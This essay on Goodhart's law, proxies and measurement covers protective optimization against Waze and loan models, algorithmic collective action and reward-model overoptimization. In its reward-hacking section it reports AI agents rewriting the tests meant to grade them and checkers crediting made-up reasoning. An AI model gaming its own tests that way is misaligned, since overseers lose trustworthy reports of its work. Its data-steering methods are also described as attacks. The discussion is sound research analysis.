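Kulynych and colleagues designed a protective optimization technology (POT) for Leonia using a map of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, with an estimated travel time for each segment. They assumed that Waze sends drivers through the borough whenever that is faster than staying on the highway. The borough can slow traffic on a segment, for example with speed bumps or a lower speed limit, at a cost equal to the segment's length. They sought the set of changes with the lowest total cost that leaves no path through town faster than the highway. If two four-minute paths share a two-minute stretch and the highway takes five minutes, adding a minute to the shared stretch blocks both.

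Crossing Leonia normally takes about four minutes, so drivers start coming through when the highway slows to about 31 mph. The changes lower that threshold:

| Most time the borough may add to a segment | Highway speed at which through-traffic starts |
|---|---|
| None | 31 mph |
| 25% | 26 mph |
| 75% | 19 mph |

The percentages refer to travel time. A street where people drove at 25 mph would slow to 20 mph under the 25 percent limit and to about 14 mph under the 75 percent limit. Residents have to use these streets too, so their trips would take longer. The burden would be greater in Lieusaint, a larger French town where the same method lowers the threshold from 16 mph to below 10. And if traffic on the highway stops completely, no amount of slowing the streets will keep drivers out.

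In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), Kelcie Ralph, a planning professor at Rutgers University, proposed narrower streets, diverters and one-way systems. The borough instead banned outsiders from most of its streets at rush hour, with a $200 penalty. A judge struck down the ban that August because it affected a state road and the state's transportation department had not approved it (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). The state's lawyers mentioned that towns may change speed limits without approval, though this exception doesn't cover measures that affect a state highway. Measures to slow traffic on side streets might therefore have survived in court.

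The borough passed revised rules, which the state's transportation commissioner rejected in 2020. The Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the rejection on appeal in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The commissioner had concluded from the department's traffic counts that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge did not cause Leonia's rush-hour traffic. If so, the POT would have slowed everyone down to keep out cars that weren't the problem. Kulynych and colleagues plausibly argue that affected people know their own utility better than a provider does, but people can know how bad the traffic is without knowing its cause.

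### Repaying loans to change a model

In the other case, a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, and some people with little money in their accounts are refused even though they would repay. In this POT, volunteers take out loans and repay them so that the model learns from more favourable data when the bank next trains it.

In a simplified version, a bank has made ten loans to people with low balances, five of whom repaid, and it lends only to groups with a repayment rate above 60 percent. If three volunteers with low balances borrow and repay, the rate becomes 8 out of 13, or about 62 percent, and the bank starts lending to the group. People who would have repaid now get loans, but so do people who won't repay, because the volunteers have made the group look more reliable than it is.

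Kulynych and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 German loan applications, 70 percent of which led to loans that were repaid. They trained the bank's model on 800 applications and tested it on the other 200, where it was correct 75.5 percent of the time. The volunteers could only take loans that the existing model would approve. An algorithm chose among possible loans by retraining the model with each one added and scoring the result by its errors on the target group, with a penalty for changing decisions about other applicants.

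Ten extra loans, equal to 1.25 percent of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers also took out loans before the retraining. Wrongful refusals of everyone else stayed about the same on average. But the bank also approved more people in the target group who would default, and this number rose sharply from the seventh loan onwards.

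The experiment gave the volunteers the advantages of knowing the bank's training data, having the money to repay, and having the right personal circumstances. Kulynych and colleagues also doubt whether the goal was a good one. Banks that price loans by risk charge poorer people more, so helping them borrow may in the long run cost them what little they own. The researchers aren't sure that any technology can fix that.

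### Whose benefit, and at whose expense?

In Leonia, $B_{\text{pot}}$ is 1 if Waze sends nobody through town and 0 otherwise. A plan that pushes every car into the next town therefore scores as well as one that keeps them all on the highway. The residents' objective leaves out the effects on their neighbours, just as the objective it replaced left out the effects on Leonia.

Kulynych and colleagues concede that their tool will probably move the traffic somewhere else, and that the loan scheme moves a cost to the bank. They reply that POTs are meant to help people with little other recourse, not to produce the best result for everybody, and that moving a harm can be worthwhile if it does less damage elsewhere. This is reasonable, but somebody has to compare the damage in both places, and the Leonia calculation covers only one.

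They are also uncomfortable with their own mathematics. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's objection that maximizing total welfare ignores how it is distributed, and admit that they "struggled to express POTs in the utilitarian logic". They hope for other economic models and rely on altruism, since a volunteer who borrows money for a stranger's benefit isn't maximizing their own gain. Sen's objection seems stronger against $B$ than against $U$, because the affected people need $U$ only to predict what the provider will do, which doesn't require it to measure anyone's welfare.

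Providers can fight back, and other groups can deploy POTs of their own. Kulynych and colleagues accept that whoever has the most knowledge and money is likely to win such an arms race, and they want designers to build tools for the less powerful. They add that a provider that blocks a POT exposes how much it depends on keeping control. On this view, a POT achieves something even when it doesn't work, which makes failure hard to recognize. But exposure will not reduce the traffic in Leonia unless someone with power over the provider acts.

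### Algorithmic collective action

A single loan or résumé has almost no effect on a model trained on thousands of them. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how large a group must be to redirect a firm's optimization. Suppose some freelancers want a job platform's software to credit them with a certain skill. They all add the same rare character to their résumés and label those résumés with the skill. Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of all freelancers, and $\xi$ the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the character. If the platform trains the best possible classifier on this data, the chance that a résumé with the character gets the desired label is at least

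$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the character and $\Delta$ is 1, a group of just 0.1 percent of freelancers succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

Experiments on almost 30,000 real résumés supported the theory. The group succeeded nearly every time after changing fewer than 100 résumés, or a few hundred if members could change the text but not the labels. Better-trained models were easier to steer. This tactic only helps people whose data the firm trains on, and many of the people a system harms, like the residents of Leonia, may not be among them.

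Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant different characters for different purposes. In one case, groups that succeeded almost every time when acting alone saw their success rate fall to nearly 25 percent when both acted, apparently because the model's software treated the two characters as the same. Neither group could easily have foreseen this conflict. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) have since derived guarantees that each group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

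Protecting individuals' privacy may make it harder for them to act as a group. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person, usually by capping each example's influence on training and adding random noise. Using four datasets, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues found in *Crowding Out the Noise* (2025) that stronger privacy meant a group needed more members for its collective action to succeed. It also made the firm's model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues warn that companies could use privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action, though they found no specific evidence of this.

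The interests of a group and a platform sometimes align. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, studied recommendation systems that learn too little about minority tastes. They proved that, under certain conditions, other users can improve the minority's recommendations by deliberately engaging with niche items, without making anyone's recommendations worse. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books promoted ten niche ones. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy barely changed. The extra activity can also benefit a platform that wants engagement, so users may be raising the company's $U$ while protesting against the company. But organizing a group as large as the simulated one would be difficult.

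All these methods depend on the company retraining its model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) builds on POTs with a method that does not. Members of a group pool their access to an image classifier, train an imitation of it, and use the imitation to find small changes to their own pictures that make the real classifier label those pictures correctly. On standard image collections, this closed most of the accuracy gap for groups on which the classifier performed poorly. People working alone needed up to 308 times as many queries to get similar results.

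Security researchers would call many of these methods attacks. Karan and colleagues object that dividing people into attackers and defenders assumes that the system is good for everyone and worth defending. But people can also use these methods to do harm. A gang that planned to default on its later loans could begin as the volunteers did, by borrowing and repaying, and the bank's data would look the same in both cases.

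## Goodhart's law and the idea of a true objective behind the proxy

The volunteers who borrowed and repaid loans were exploiting a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they want. The bank wanted to know who would repay in future and relied on records of who had repaid before. Once people acted with the records in mind, the records predicted repayment less well. Failures like this are usually called Goodhart's law, although the economist Charles Goodhart first stated it about something narrower.

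In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so many began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with total income, and therefore with inflation. Britain changed its system in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

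By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock might have explained some of this, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the counts that central banks had chosen as targets. One reason is that banks can invent new kinds of account. Suppose the target covers current accounts, and banks start offering a savings account that customers can spend from almost as easily. Customers move their money, so the official count grows more slowly while spending continues as before.

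At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, arguably earlier, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell held that the more people base decisions on an indicator, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, gave the idea the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

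Goodhart's regularity connected money and income, both of which statisticians could measure, so they could see it collapse by plotting one against the other. Strathern's version is more general, but unlike Goodhart's, it doesn't specify what a good measure is supposed to measure.

### Half of a high score is luck

The alignment literature distinguishes two functions, a true objective $V$ and a proxy $U$. (In Leonia, $U$ stood for a provider's gain instead.) Manheim and Garrabrant, who use different letters, define the true objective as the goal of a "regulator", whoever is trying to steer the system. The true objective assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on $V$, so it selects states where $U$ is high.

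In their simplest case, the proxy equals the objective plus random error:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone picks an option with $U = 2$. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and contribute to the total in the same way, there is no reason to credit one with more of the 2 than the other. The expected value of $V$ is therefore only 1. More generally, for bell curves with mean 0,

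$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error had three times the variance of $V$, an option at $U = 2$ would have an expected $V$ of 0.5. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. The same thing happened to the investor who bought the share with the highest estimated return.

They say nobody can avoid it, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it may be the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Both are right in a way. Anyone who knows the variances can correct the estimate from 2 to 1, and so won't be disappointed. But the correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because equal error shrinks every score by the same factor. An option at 1.5 with an error variance of 1 has an expected $V$ of 0.75, which beats the noisier option at 2.

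*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this isn't Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, because expected $V$ is half of $U$ both before and after selection, and a higher $U$ is always better on average.

That reassuring result depends on the shape of the error as well as its size. Suppose the proxy is exactly right 99 percent of the time and otherwise wrong by 10, equally often in each direction. The error still has mean 0 and variance 1. An option at $U = 4$ has an expected $V$ of almost exactly 4, but at $U = 6$ the expected $V$ is about −3.9. A true 6 is so rare that a score of 6 is about a hundred times more likely to come from a true −4 with an error of +10 than from a true 6 with no error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If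 extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Errors can also depend on the goal, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version that allows for this.

### Three ways for the relationship to break

Manheim and Garrabrant's other variants are closer to what Goodhart saw. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well but read too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for.

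Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the metric without improving their learning. This can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly. A company might correctly identify the windiest valley and then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

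Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Goodhart's banks are another example if they designed new accounts to get around the target.

The variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. A better wind gauge, for instance, would fix the extremal example but would not stop people from breeding cobras to collect a bounty.

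### Measuring against a "gold" objective

An experimenter must know $V$ to see $U$ diverge from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way around this in language models. Companies often train such models against a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking the results with people would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and then optimized against the proxies.

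One of their methods, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The average gold score of the chosen answers followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gold score would peak at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. By $d = 4$ it would be back where it started. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger proxies and more data made the decline milder.

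Regressional Goodhart with bell-curve errors can't explain the decline, since the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even when extra words no longer help.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys what has happened since. Developers now also train models on scores from AI judges and from programs that check answers or run tests. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a correct guess with made-up reasoning. Some models working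 as agents have even rewritten the tests meant to grade them, though whether such a model is pursuing the reward is a separate question. Wang and colleagues argue that stronger models make the problem worse because they are better at finding where a simplified score and the intended goal differ.

### What has to be true of $V$

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the true objective was a neural network, the gold model, which could score any answer and was finished before they trained the first proxy. They had chosen this objective themselves, so there was no dispute over whose it was. They could also plot gold and proxy scores on the same axis after recentring and rescaling them. The decline in gold scores therefore shows that one network's imitation of another breaks down under optimization. It doesn't show how far the gold model was from what anybody wanted, and Gao and colleagues name this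 as the main limitation of their work.

Outside the laboratory, none of these conditions is guaranteed. Eckersley's theorems concern values that no single function can satisfy, and a town that has never weighed quiet streets against fast buses may have no $V$ for its bus planners to approximate. People also work out what they care about by seeing what a measure leaves out, as Boston's parents did with the new timetable. Sometimes their objections express an objective they already had, but people may also settle on an objective by objecting, even if it later seems to have been there all along.

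A true objective is also someone's objective. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme it belongs to the regulator, and anyone who interferes for other reasons is an adversary. For Waze, it is an adversarial Goodhart effect when people living near its shortcuts report road closures to divert drivers, but those people see themselves as correcting an objective that left them out. Wang and colleagues define the true objective as "what developers actually want", but elsewhere describe reward scores as compressing human values. A developer who wants engaged users and a user who wants a short answer have different objectives, so the same answer can hack the reward by one's standard but not the other's.

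Requiring a proxy and the true objective to share a scale is stronger than requiring them to rank outcomes the same way. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective, which requires only an order. They also define a "proxy gap" by subtracting one score from the other, which requires common units. If three answers are truly worth 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy scores them 2, 4 and 6, the gaps are −1, −2 and −3, yet maximizing the proxy selects the best answer every time. Somebody has to decide how to turn different kinds of value into one number, a process sociologists call commensuration, and writing $U = V + X$ assumes they have already done so.

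Goodhart's law is still useful when $V$ is incomplete. Nobody who paid for dead cobras wanted more live ones, and that one comparison is enough to call the bounty a failure. We need a complete objective function only for larger claims, such as how much value was lost by using the proxy or which policy would have been best.

### Health costs and health needs

The idea of a true objective behind a proxy is most plausible when people can find that objective without using the proxy. One example is the health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It scored patients by predicting what their treatment would cost. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the health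 system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18 percent to about 47 percent.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions, but one lives far from a clinic and costs $4,000 a year while the other costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will still give the second patient priority. Costs were a biased measure of illness before any optimization, and the resulting error doesn't average out as random noise would.

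The patients' illnesses existed before anyone predicted their costs, and doctors could diagnose them without looking at a bill, so it is reasonable to say the algorithm missed something real. But illness is not quite the same as need. A programme might help a moderately ill person who keeps missing appointments more than a very ill person whose care is already as good as it can be, and someone has to decide which of them needs it more. The criticism of the algorithm holds whichever way they decide, because costs put the two patients above in the wrong order as long as extra care would help both equally.

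### Is proof a proxy for understanding?

A recent dispute in mathematics is a harder case. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous open problems as a benchmark. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The signatories accept that AI can solve such problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

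Their argument fits the causal variant well. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people needed insight to find one. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If a machine can find solutions another way, and faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems may rise without much gain in understanding.

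More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from working on problems they fail to solve. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which made later lessons on polynomials easier. But Gowers thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those, like Gowers, who value understanding as a means to solving problems. The declaration calls understanding the "primary goal", which treats solving problems, the goal of Gowers's group, as a proxy for understanding.

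*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) raises other doubts. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but calls understanding "not canonical but relative". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the declaration about understanding but asks why universities have spent decades rewarding something else, hiring postdocs by their publication lists and counting papers and citations. An observer who inferred the profession's objective from its behaviour, as economists infer preferences from purchases, might well conclude that the objective was published proofs.

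Doğan's point doesn't refute the declaration, since people can sincerely want something that their institutions reward badly. Gowers's point doesn't refute it either, since a mathematician at either end of the spectrum could prefer a proof that somebody understands to the same proof that nobody does. The warning about mass-produced results depends on little more than that preference. The part Gowers rejects is the much stronger claim that understanding is the one true goal.

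Even those who accept the goal need some way to recognize progress towards it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone might have thought of an idea. Unlike a proof, which can open with an unexplained definition, a motivated explanation may introduce a definition only after establishing the problem it addresses, and it may begin with an idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, admits to an obvious bias and concedes that this standard is "squishier" than proof. A program such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but a reader has to judge whether a motivated explanation makes clear where each new idea came from, and an expert and a student may disagree.

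## How measures change what they measure

If universities gave credit for motivated explanations, mathematicians would presumably write more of them, and hiring committees would have to agree on what counts as one. After some years, young mathematicians might care more about explaining ideas than their teachers did. The measure would then have changed the goal as well as the behaviour. The formula $U = V + X$, where the proxy $U$ is the true objective $V$ plus an error $X$, cannot represent this change because it assumes $V$ stays the same however people use $U$.

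Sociologists of quantification study how people produce numbers and what then happens to the things they count. Much of their work challenges the idea that a measure is an imperfect reading of a quantity that existed before anyone measured it.

### Agreeing before measuring

In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens drew attention to commensuration, which means comparing different things on a common scale, as prices do for goods and exam marks do for pupils. This turns every difference into a matter of more or less, which some people object to. In the 1970s, the US government wanted to build a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation at Fort McDowell, and it offered to buy the land. The Yavapai voted against selling. Espeland, who wrote a book about the dispute, reports that they saw the land as part of who they were, so any price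 misdescribed it. On this account, an economist who concluded that the offer was too low would misread the refusal, as if someone who wouldn't put a price on losing a friend were asking for more money.

The French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières held that people have to agree on conventions of equivalence, which are rules for treating different cases as the same, before they can measure anything. International guidelines, for example, class people as unemployed if they have no work, are looking for it and could start soon. Anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week counts as employed. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 90 have full-time jobs, 3 worked for two hours last week, 5 have no job and are looking for one, and 2 want a job but have given up looking. The 2 who have given up aren't counted in the labour force, so the unemployment rate is 5 out of 98, or about 5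 percent. Counting everyone without a full-time job as unemployed would make it 10 percent.

The rate did not exist before the conventions, so neither figure measures it more accurately. But the ten people's circumstances did exist, and a statistician who overlooked one of the five job-seekers would be wrong under either convention.

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials tend to tie themselves to rules like these when others distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences, turned cost-benefit analysis into a strict set of rules while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers also calculated, but their social standing was more secure and they could rely more openly on their own judgement. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without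 seeming to decide". Explicit rules protect distrusted officials because critics can check the sums and nobody seems to have used any discretion.

If Porter is right, officials may pick a measure because they can defend it in a hostile hearing, whether or not it is the most accurate. A planner may know that a wetland matters and still leave it out of the analysis, since any figure for it would be easy to attack.

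### Ranking law schools

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. For much of that time, surveys of a school's reputation made up 40 percent of its score. Selectivity, which included students' test scores and college grades, made up 25 percent, graduates' employment 20 percent, and spending and other resources 15 percent.

Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, studied how this affected the schools. They interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, and visited schools. They found that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring or evaluating them, which they call reactivity. They identified two main mechanisms behind it in a 2007 article.

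A ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two law schools are almost equally good, but a small difference in their scores puts one ten places above the other. Applicants notice the gap in rank, and more of the strongest ones choose the higher school, so its test results go up the next year. Lawyers and professors filling in the reputation survey know little about most of the schools on the list, so some of them fall back on last year's ranking. The two schools are now further apart than they were, and the ranking looks more accurate than it was when it came out. *Do Rankings Matter?*, a statistical study by Sauder and Lancaster, supports the first step in this process. It found that a school's rank affected how many people applied and how strong those applicants were.

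The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. A school that trains local lawyers in the evenings and one that trains future judges used to be different kinds of school, but on a single list the first becomes a lower-ranked version of the second.

Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Careers staff tracked down graduates to record whether they had jobs, when they could have been advising current students. When the ranking counted only full-time students' results, some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time courses. The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. Sauder was unimpressed, saying "It's a continual game" in an interview in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety*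 (2016), an article about the book he wrote with Espeland.

Interviews alone can't establish how much of this the rankings caused. Deans who dislike rankings have a motive to blame them, and since the magazine ranked almost every accredited school, there was no good comparison group. Law schools were also competing for able students before 1990. The evidence is stronger where behaviour followed the details of the scoring rules. For example, it is hard to think of an educational reason to send low-scoring students in particular to evening classes.

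### A formula and the prices it predicted

Reactivity can also make a measure more accurate. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for what an option should cost. It uses the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. With an interest rate of zero, a one-year right to buy a $100 share for $100 should cost about $8 if volatility is 20 percent a year and about $12 if it is 30 percent.

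In a 2003 study, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo used interviews and historical records to reconstruct what happened next. In the exchange's first months, market prices commonly differed from the formula's by 30 to 40 percent. By the late 1970s, the typical gap was about 2 percent.

Traders had started to use the formula. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which they carried onto the trading floor. A trader who saw an option selling for $10 when the sheet put it at $8 would sell it, and enough such sales would push the price towards $8. The formula also helped the exchange answer critics who thought options were just gambling, which helped the market grow. As trading became cheaper and borrowing easier, the market came closer to the formula's assumptions, which had been unrealistic in 1973. MacKenzie calls it performativity when using an economic model makes the economy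 more like the model.

The stock market crash of October 1987 makes it harder to believe that the formula was right from the start and traders simply learned the correct prices. Nobody can observe a share's future volatility, so researchers usually test the formula by working backwards from option prices to the volatility they imply. If the formula holds, options on the same share with the same end date should all imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price. Before the crash, they roughly did. Since then, options that pay out after a steep fall have implied higher volatility than the others, as if traders were charging extra for insurance against another crash.

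The crash also shows that widespread use couldn't keep the formula true. MacKenzie accepts that not every formula would have worked in the first place, since traders who followed a bad enough one would have lost money and given it up.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process he calls value capture. People start with values that are rich and subtle, or that they are still working out. Their surroundings offer a simplified version, usually with a number attached, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to feel healthier and end up walking around the house late at night to reach 10,000 steps. Nguyen is less concerned about a dean who thinks a ranking is nonsense and pursues a higher rank only to keep the job than about people who stop thinking the ranking is nonsense.

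Nguyen gives law school applicants as one example. Before there was an official ranking, they had to consider what they wanted from a legal education, and different people reached different answers. Once the ranking existed, many assumed that the best school for them was the highest-ranked one that would take them.

Nguyen's objection builds on Porter's history. Institutions design numbers for use across different settings, so they leave out whatever only makes sense locally. Someone who adopts such a number as a personal goal gets a value that wasn't designed for any particular person. The objection seems right in many cases, but it can't apply to every value that comes from outside, because nobody invents all of their own values. A person with a vague resolution to exercise may do better with a step count than without one, and Nguyen grants that simple, clear goals have benefits. The step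 count becomes a problem when the person can no longer ask whether it is doing them any good.

Value capture is also hard to detect. A dean who has adopted the ranking's values and one who is only protecting their job behave the same way as long as the ranking matters to their careers. To tell them apart, we would need to see what each did once the ranking stopped mattering to their careers.

### How much was there before the measure?

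The strong reading of this research is that no true objective exists before the measure. The weak reading is that people already had an objective, but it was incomplete, and the measure altered it. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), who reviewed the research on quantification, caution against seeking a single account for every setting, and each reading seems to suit some cases better than others.

The strong thesis is plausible for the idea of the best law school in the country. Which school ranks first can depend on how much weight reputation gets relative to graduates' jobs, just as the best bus plan depended on the weight given to access. A magazine chose the weights for law schools, and no fact about legal education had settled them beforehand.

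The strong thesis is much less plausible for the separate ingredients of a ranking. Whether a graduate worked in a law firm or a beauty salon didn't depend on what the form allowed the school to report. The thesis also makes the word "gaming" hard to understand. If a good school were nothing more than a highly ranked one, a school that raised its rank by moving its weaker students to evening classes would have become better. Sauder's complaint made sense to readers because they had some idea of a good school apart from the ranking. Yale Law School had one too. Although it had come first every year, it withdrew its cooperation in 2022, saying that the rankings discouraged schools from supporting poorer students and careers in public service. Yale risked less by withdrawing than a school in ninetieth place would have, but it was at least appealing to a standard that the magazine hadn't supplied.

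Researchers in psychology and education have long had a way to test measures of things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, social class or a teacher's effectiveness. They call these things constructs, and a measure has construct validity if its results mean what people take them to mean. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by the computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, brought this idea to computing and broke it down into several tests. For a program that scores teachers by the improvement in their pupils' exam results, one test is whether exam results cover enough of what good teaching involves. Another is whether the scores agree with other evidence about the same teachers, such as classroom observations. The scores should also predict what a measure of good teaching ought to predict, and they should not closely follow something else, like the wealth of the pupils'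 parents. A further test, consequential validity, concerns what happens once schools start using the scores, for instance whether teachers drop every subject that isn't on the exam.

The strong thesis denies that there is a true quantity of teaching quality before anyone measures it, but Jacobs and Wallach don't require one. They treat fairness, for example, as an essentially contested construct, one that people understand in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Designers then have to state which understanding they are using and test the measure against it. For this they need an account of the construct that doesn't come from the measure and could show the measure to be wrong. The health-care algorithm that used costs in place of needs fails this test on any reasonable account of need. The weak thesis leaves room for an independent account, but the strong thesis, taken literally, would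 leave nothing to test a measure against.

Reactivity creates a problem for some of these tests. A law school's rank agrees with its reputation among professors, but this is weaker evidence for the ranking because the professors have read it. In 1978 the option formula agreed with market prices partly because traders could consult the formula's prices. The more a measure has influenced other evidence, the more closely that evidence can agree with it. Agreement is stronger evidence for a measure if the other evidence predates the measure's publication or comes from people who had no reason to care about the measure.

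### A cap on perplexity

A proposal from November 2026 would make a new measure important to every leading AI company. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word, or piece of a word, that actually came next in a text of $N$ of them, then

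$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. $L$ is the loss that developers minimize in pretraining, the first stage of training, but here they calculate it on text excluded from the training data.

Pachocki sees the many techniques for building AI systems mostly as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on vast amounts of data. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes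 relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI took the test text from its own code, and other companies use different data. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. A common limit would therefore need common conventions first, in the order Desrosières described. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as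 a pacing proposal*, expect that a third party could assemble a shared set of test texts fairly easily.

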